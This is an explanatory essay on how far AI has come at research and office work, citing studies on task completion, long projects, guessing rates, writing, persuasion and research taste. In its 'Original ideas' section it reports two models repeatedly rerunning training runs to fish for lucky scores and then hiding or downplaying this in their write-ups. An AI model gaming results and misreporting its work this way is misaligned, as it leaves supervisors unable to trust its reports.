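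The test is small, and staff at one organisation, Epoch, set the standard, so a good researcher from elsewhere might fail some of the requirements at first. But a competent researcher anywhere should have caught the mistake about the failed runs.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has far more tasks to draw on, because its researchers hand work to agents every day. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents finished, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

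The success rate varied greatly with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Agents did worst at writing code for serving models, which a computer can partly check, and did well at communication, which is much harder to check, so the results don't divide neatly into technical work that AI can do and judgement that it can't. One possible reason is that code for serving models has to fit into a large system that the agent doesn't know well. Another is that researchers choose what to delegate and may give agents harder programming jobs than writing jobs. According to Infobae's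 *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may also explain part of the rise since March.

An agent that does well on single tasks can still need a lot of supervision. If it has a 46% chance of success at each task, it will complete a project of four tasks in a row about 4% of the time. Even at 79%, it will do so only 39% of the time. A person who checks each result can send the failures back, so agents can be very useful long before they can work alone. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

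OpenAI also asked researchers to say who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. Those working on the first stage of training credited people with every idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another claimed the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea, Infobae reports.

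These are the recollections of a few people, and it is hard to divide credit for ideas that come out of a conversation. They suggest that AI's share of the ideas was small but no longer zero. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI at coming up with ideas for long. Others said agents still lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that people had to review closely before running it on a larger scale.

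Agents also did little of the high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which covers data up to August. That may be because they plan badly or because researchers want to set the direction themselves, and we can't tell which from usage figures.

### Projects that last for days or weeks

AI has already stayed on task for more than a week. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with windows, a login screen and an installer. This is far beyond what the time horizons measured in 2025 would suggest. But the goal was clear, many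 existing systems could serve as examples, and the agents could test at each stage whether the software ran.

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from June 2026, tests AI on messier office projects. Its 91 tasks come from projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, messages, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A busy manager could easily overlook these errors.

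Requiring perfection makes progress look slower than it is, because a model can meet nearly every requirement of a task and still fail it. On 31 of the tasks, though, no model met even half the requirements.

The Remote Labor Index compares AI's work on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis with what a paid professional delivered. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Fable 5 isn't the latest model, so the current figure is probably higher.

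The ranking of models also depends on the kind of work. GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 valuable fields, gives models up to eight hours per task by default. When it came out in early November, the best model scored 12% and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it did badly at software engineering. The same model came 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks.

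In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, describes a task closer to choosing a problem. He told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The idea seems sensible, but whether it was a good choice depends on whether customers pay for it.

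### Guessing

Someone who works alone has to know when to stop and look something up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures part of this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. For the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The first figure below comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

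| Model | Developer | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

Out of 100 such questions, GPT-6.2 Astra would invent answers to 59 and Gemini 4 Argon would invent answers to four. This gap between leading models probably reflects how their developers trained them more than any general limit on AI. A company that rewards correct answers without penalising wrong ones teaches its model to guess, and it can change how it trains the model.

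However, the rate measures only half of the ability. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score a perfect 0%. Someone who knows the limits of their knowledge also answers when they are likely to be right, so we also have to look at how many questions a model gets right. Recognising ignorance of facts is also easier than noticing flaws in one's own work. GPT-6 Astra's mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment was to trust its own flawed setup, and a model could learn to admit ignorance about dates and names without learning to notice such a flaw.

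### Original ideas

Experts have rated AI's research ideas more highly as proposals than after the ideas were carried out. In a 2024 study, experts in language processing rated a model's research proposals as more novel than those of human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal. Other experts reviewed the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for people's, and on many measures people's ideas now scored higher. Reviewers had apparently been too easily impressed by ideas that sounded new. The model is old, but the study shows why a test of originality should include carrying the ideas out.

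In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) had the models do everything themselves. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and asked them to invent a better technique for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and the records show that both knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned the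 reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own.

This is a demanding comparison, because Owen and Bye chose a paper that had already succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget probably wouldn't have matched it either. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short of its results, so a lack of original ideas can't be the only problem. The misleading write-ups are more worrying, because a supervisor who has to check everything saves much less time.

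### Writing

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared leading models with graduate-trained creative writers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Both wrote short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and readers chose between them without knowing who had written which. When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, while other readers were divided. When they trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing, though this preference was clearer for style than for quality.

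Further training reversed the experts' first verdict, so that verdict doesn't show a lasting human advantage. But imitating an admired author is a limited kind of originality, because someone else had to write in that style first.

Leading models still have peculiar habits in their ordinary prose. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compares AI-written conversations with human baselines and with paraphrases of the same text, and reports that the models overuse rare word combinations, verbs made from nouns, and other constructions known to slow readers down. The effects were smaller in essays and differed between models. Newer models don't always write better. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi quotes the media company Every, whose 30-person team called GPT-6.2 Astra "a real step back for writing".

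### Social understanding and persuasion

AI does well on written tests of social understanding. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests, with questions such as how best to respond to an upset colleague. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies. These results show that models can identify a good response, but not that they would notice a colleague going quiet halfway through a meeting.

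Persuasion is easier to test because researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after a debate. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political leaning. When GPT-4 had these facts and differed from human opponents in persuasiveness, it was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the facts, it did about as well as people. The human opponents were ordinary participants, so we can't tell from this study how GPT-4 would have done against a trial lawyer.

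In *AI #195*, Zvi says he thinks AI's persuasion improved little in 2026 compared with its other abilities. He guesses that models had already learned the tricks that work in a single conversation and would need a large leap to do better. He adds that AI companies are trying to avoid making their models more persuasive. If so, persuasion could lag for years even if it isn't especially hard for AI.

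Zvi also describes an experiment, whose ethics he questions, in which five models wrote all the messages for 15 dating profiles. The models had to admit to being bots if asked, but only eight people asked. Five of those eight were talking to Grok, which often repeated itself word for word. The experiment had no human-written messages for comparison, and writing a few friendly messages is a small part of social skill. There is little evidence on harder tasks, such as keeping a client's trust for a year or settling a dispute within a team.

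### Will judgement come last?

The best reason to expect this is that feedback is slow and disputed. A researcher may need years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing, and even then colleagues may disagree about the result. Epoch's tests fit this explanation because the models generally did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones.

Similar claims have failed before. Go players relied on a sense of good positions that they couldn't fully explain, and many people thought computers would lack it for a long time. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, playing one move that commentators first took for a mistake and later admired. Machines can therefore exercise some kinds of judgement. But a game of Go has a clear winner within hours, so AlphaGo's success is little evidence that machines can make judgements that take years to prove right or wrong.

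Tests of research taste have given contradictory results. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on TasteVal, but Zvi notes that this test may mostly measure experimental design and that some answers may have leaked. On Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which concerns AI safety research, scores have been falling over time once a shortcut is removed, and some have dropped below chance. A model with no taste should score at about chance, so lower scores suggest that the models have consistent opinions and that the people who set the answers disagree with them. Zvi says the answers may be just opinions too.

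Experts disagree with each other a great deal too. In 2014 the organisers of a leading machine-learning conference had two committees separately review the same 166 papers, and the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) found no correlation between the accepted papers' review scores and how often other researchers had since cited them. It concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

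Human graders of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, agreed with each other only 71% of the time, Under30CEO reports. Suppose one of two pieces of work is truly better, and each grader has the same independent chance of picking it. Two graders would then agree 71% of the time if each was right about 82% of the time. A perfect judge would disagree with any one grader on about 18% of the pairs, and we would count those as the judge's mistakes if we scored it against that grader.

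AI could therefore match the average expert at recognising good work fairly soon, and people might not notice. Choosing problems is different, because much of the value of research comes from a few very successful choices. We may need to compare AI with the few people who make those choices, and we can't easily tell their taste from luck. This makes choosing problems in slow-moving fields a strong candidate for the last ability AI will match in computer work, while judgement in general is a much weaker candidate.

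### Preferring a person

People sometimes want a human to do a job even when AI would do it equally well. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested this in nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. A language model wrote all the sympathetic replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Participants rated replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them, a difference that the writer's ability can't explain.

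Hiding the author is a good way to tell whether people prefer a human's work because it is better or because a human made it. If they still prefer it, as the expert readers did before the extra training, the human did something better. A preference for humans may keep priests, live musicians and some therapists in work indefinitely, but it doesn't make their abilities the last that AI will match. The main surveys of AI researchers exclude this preference for that reason.

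A preference for humans can be hard to separate from a difference in ability when the preference changes the result. A patient who trusts only human doctors may tell a doctor about a symptom but hide it from a machine. The doctor would then make the better diagnosis, even if the machine would have done equally well with the same information.
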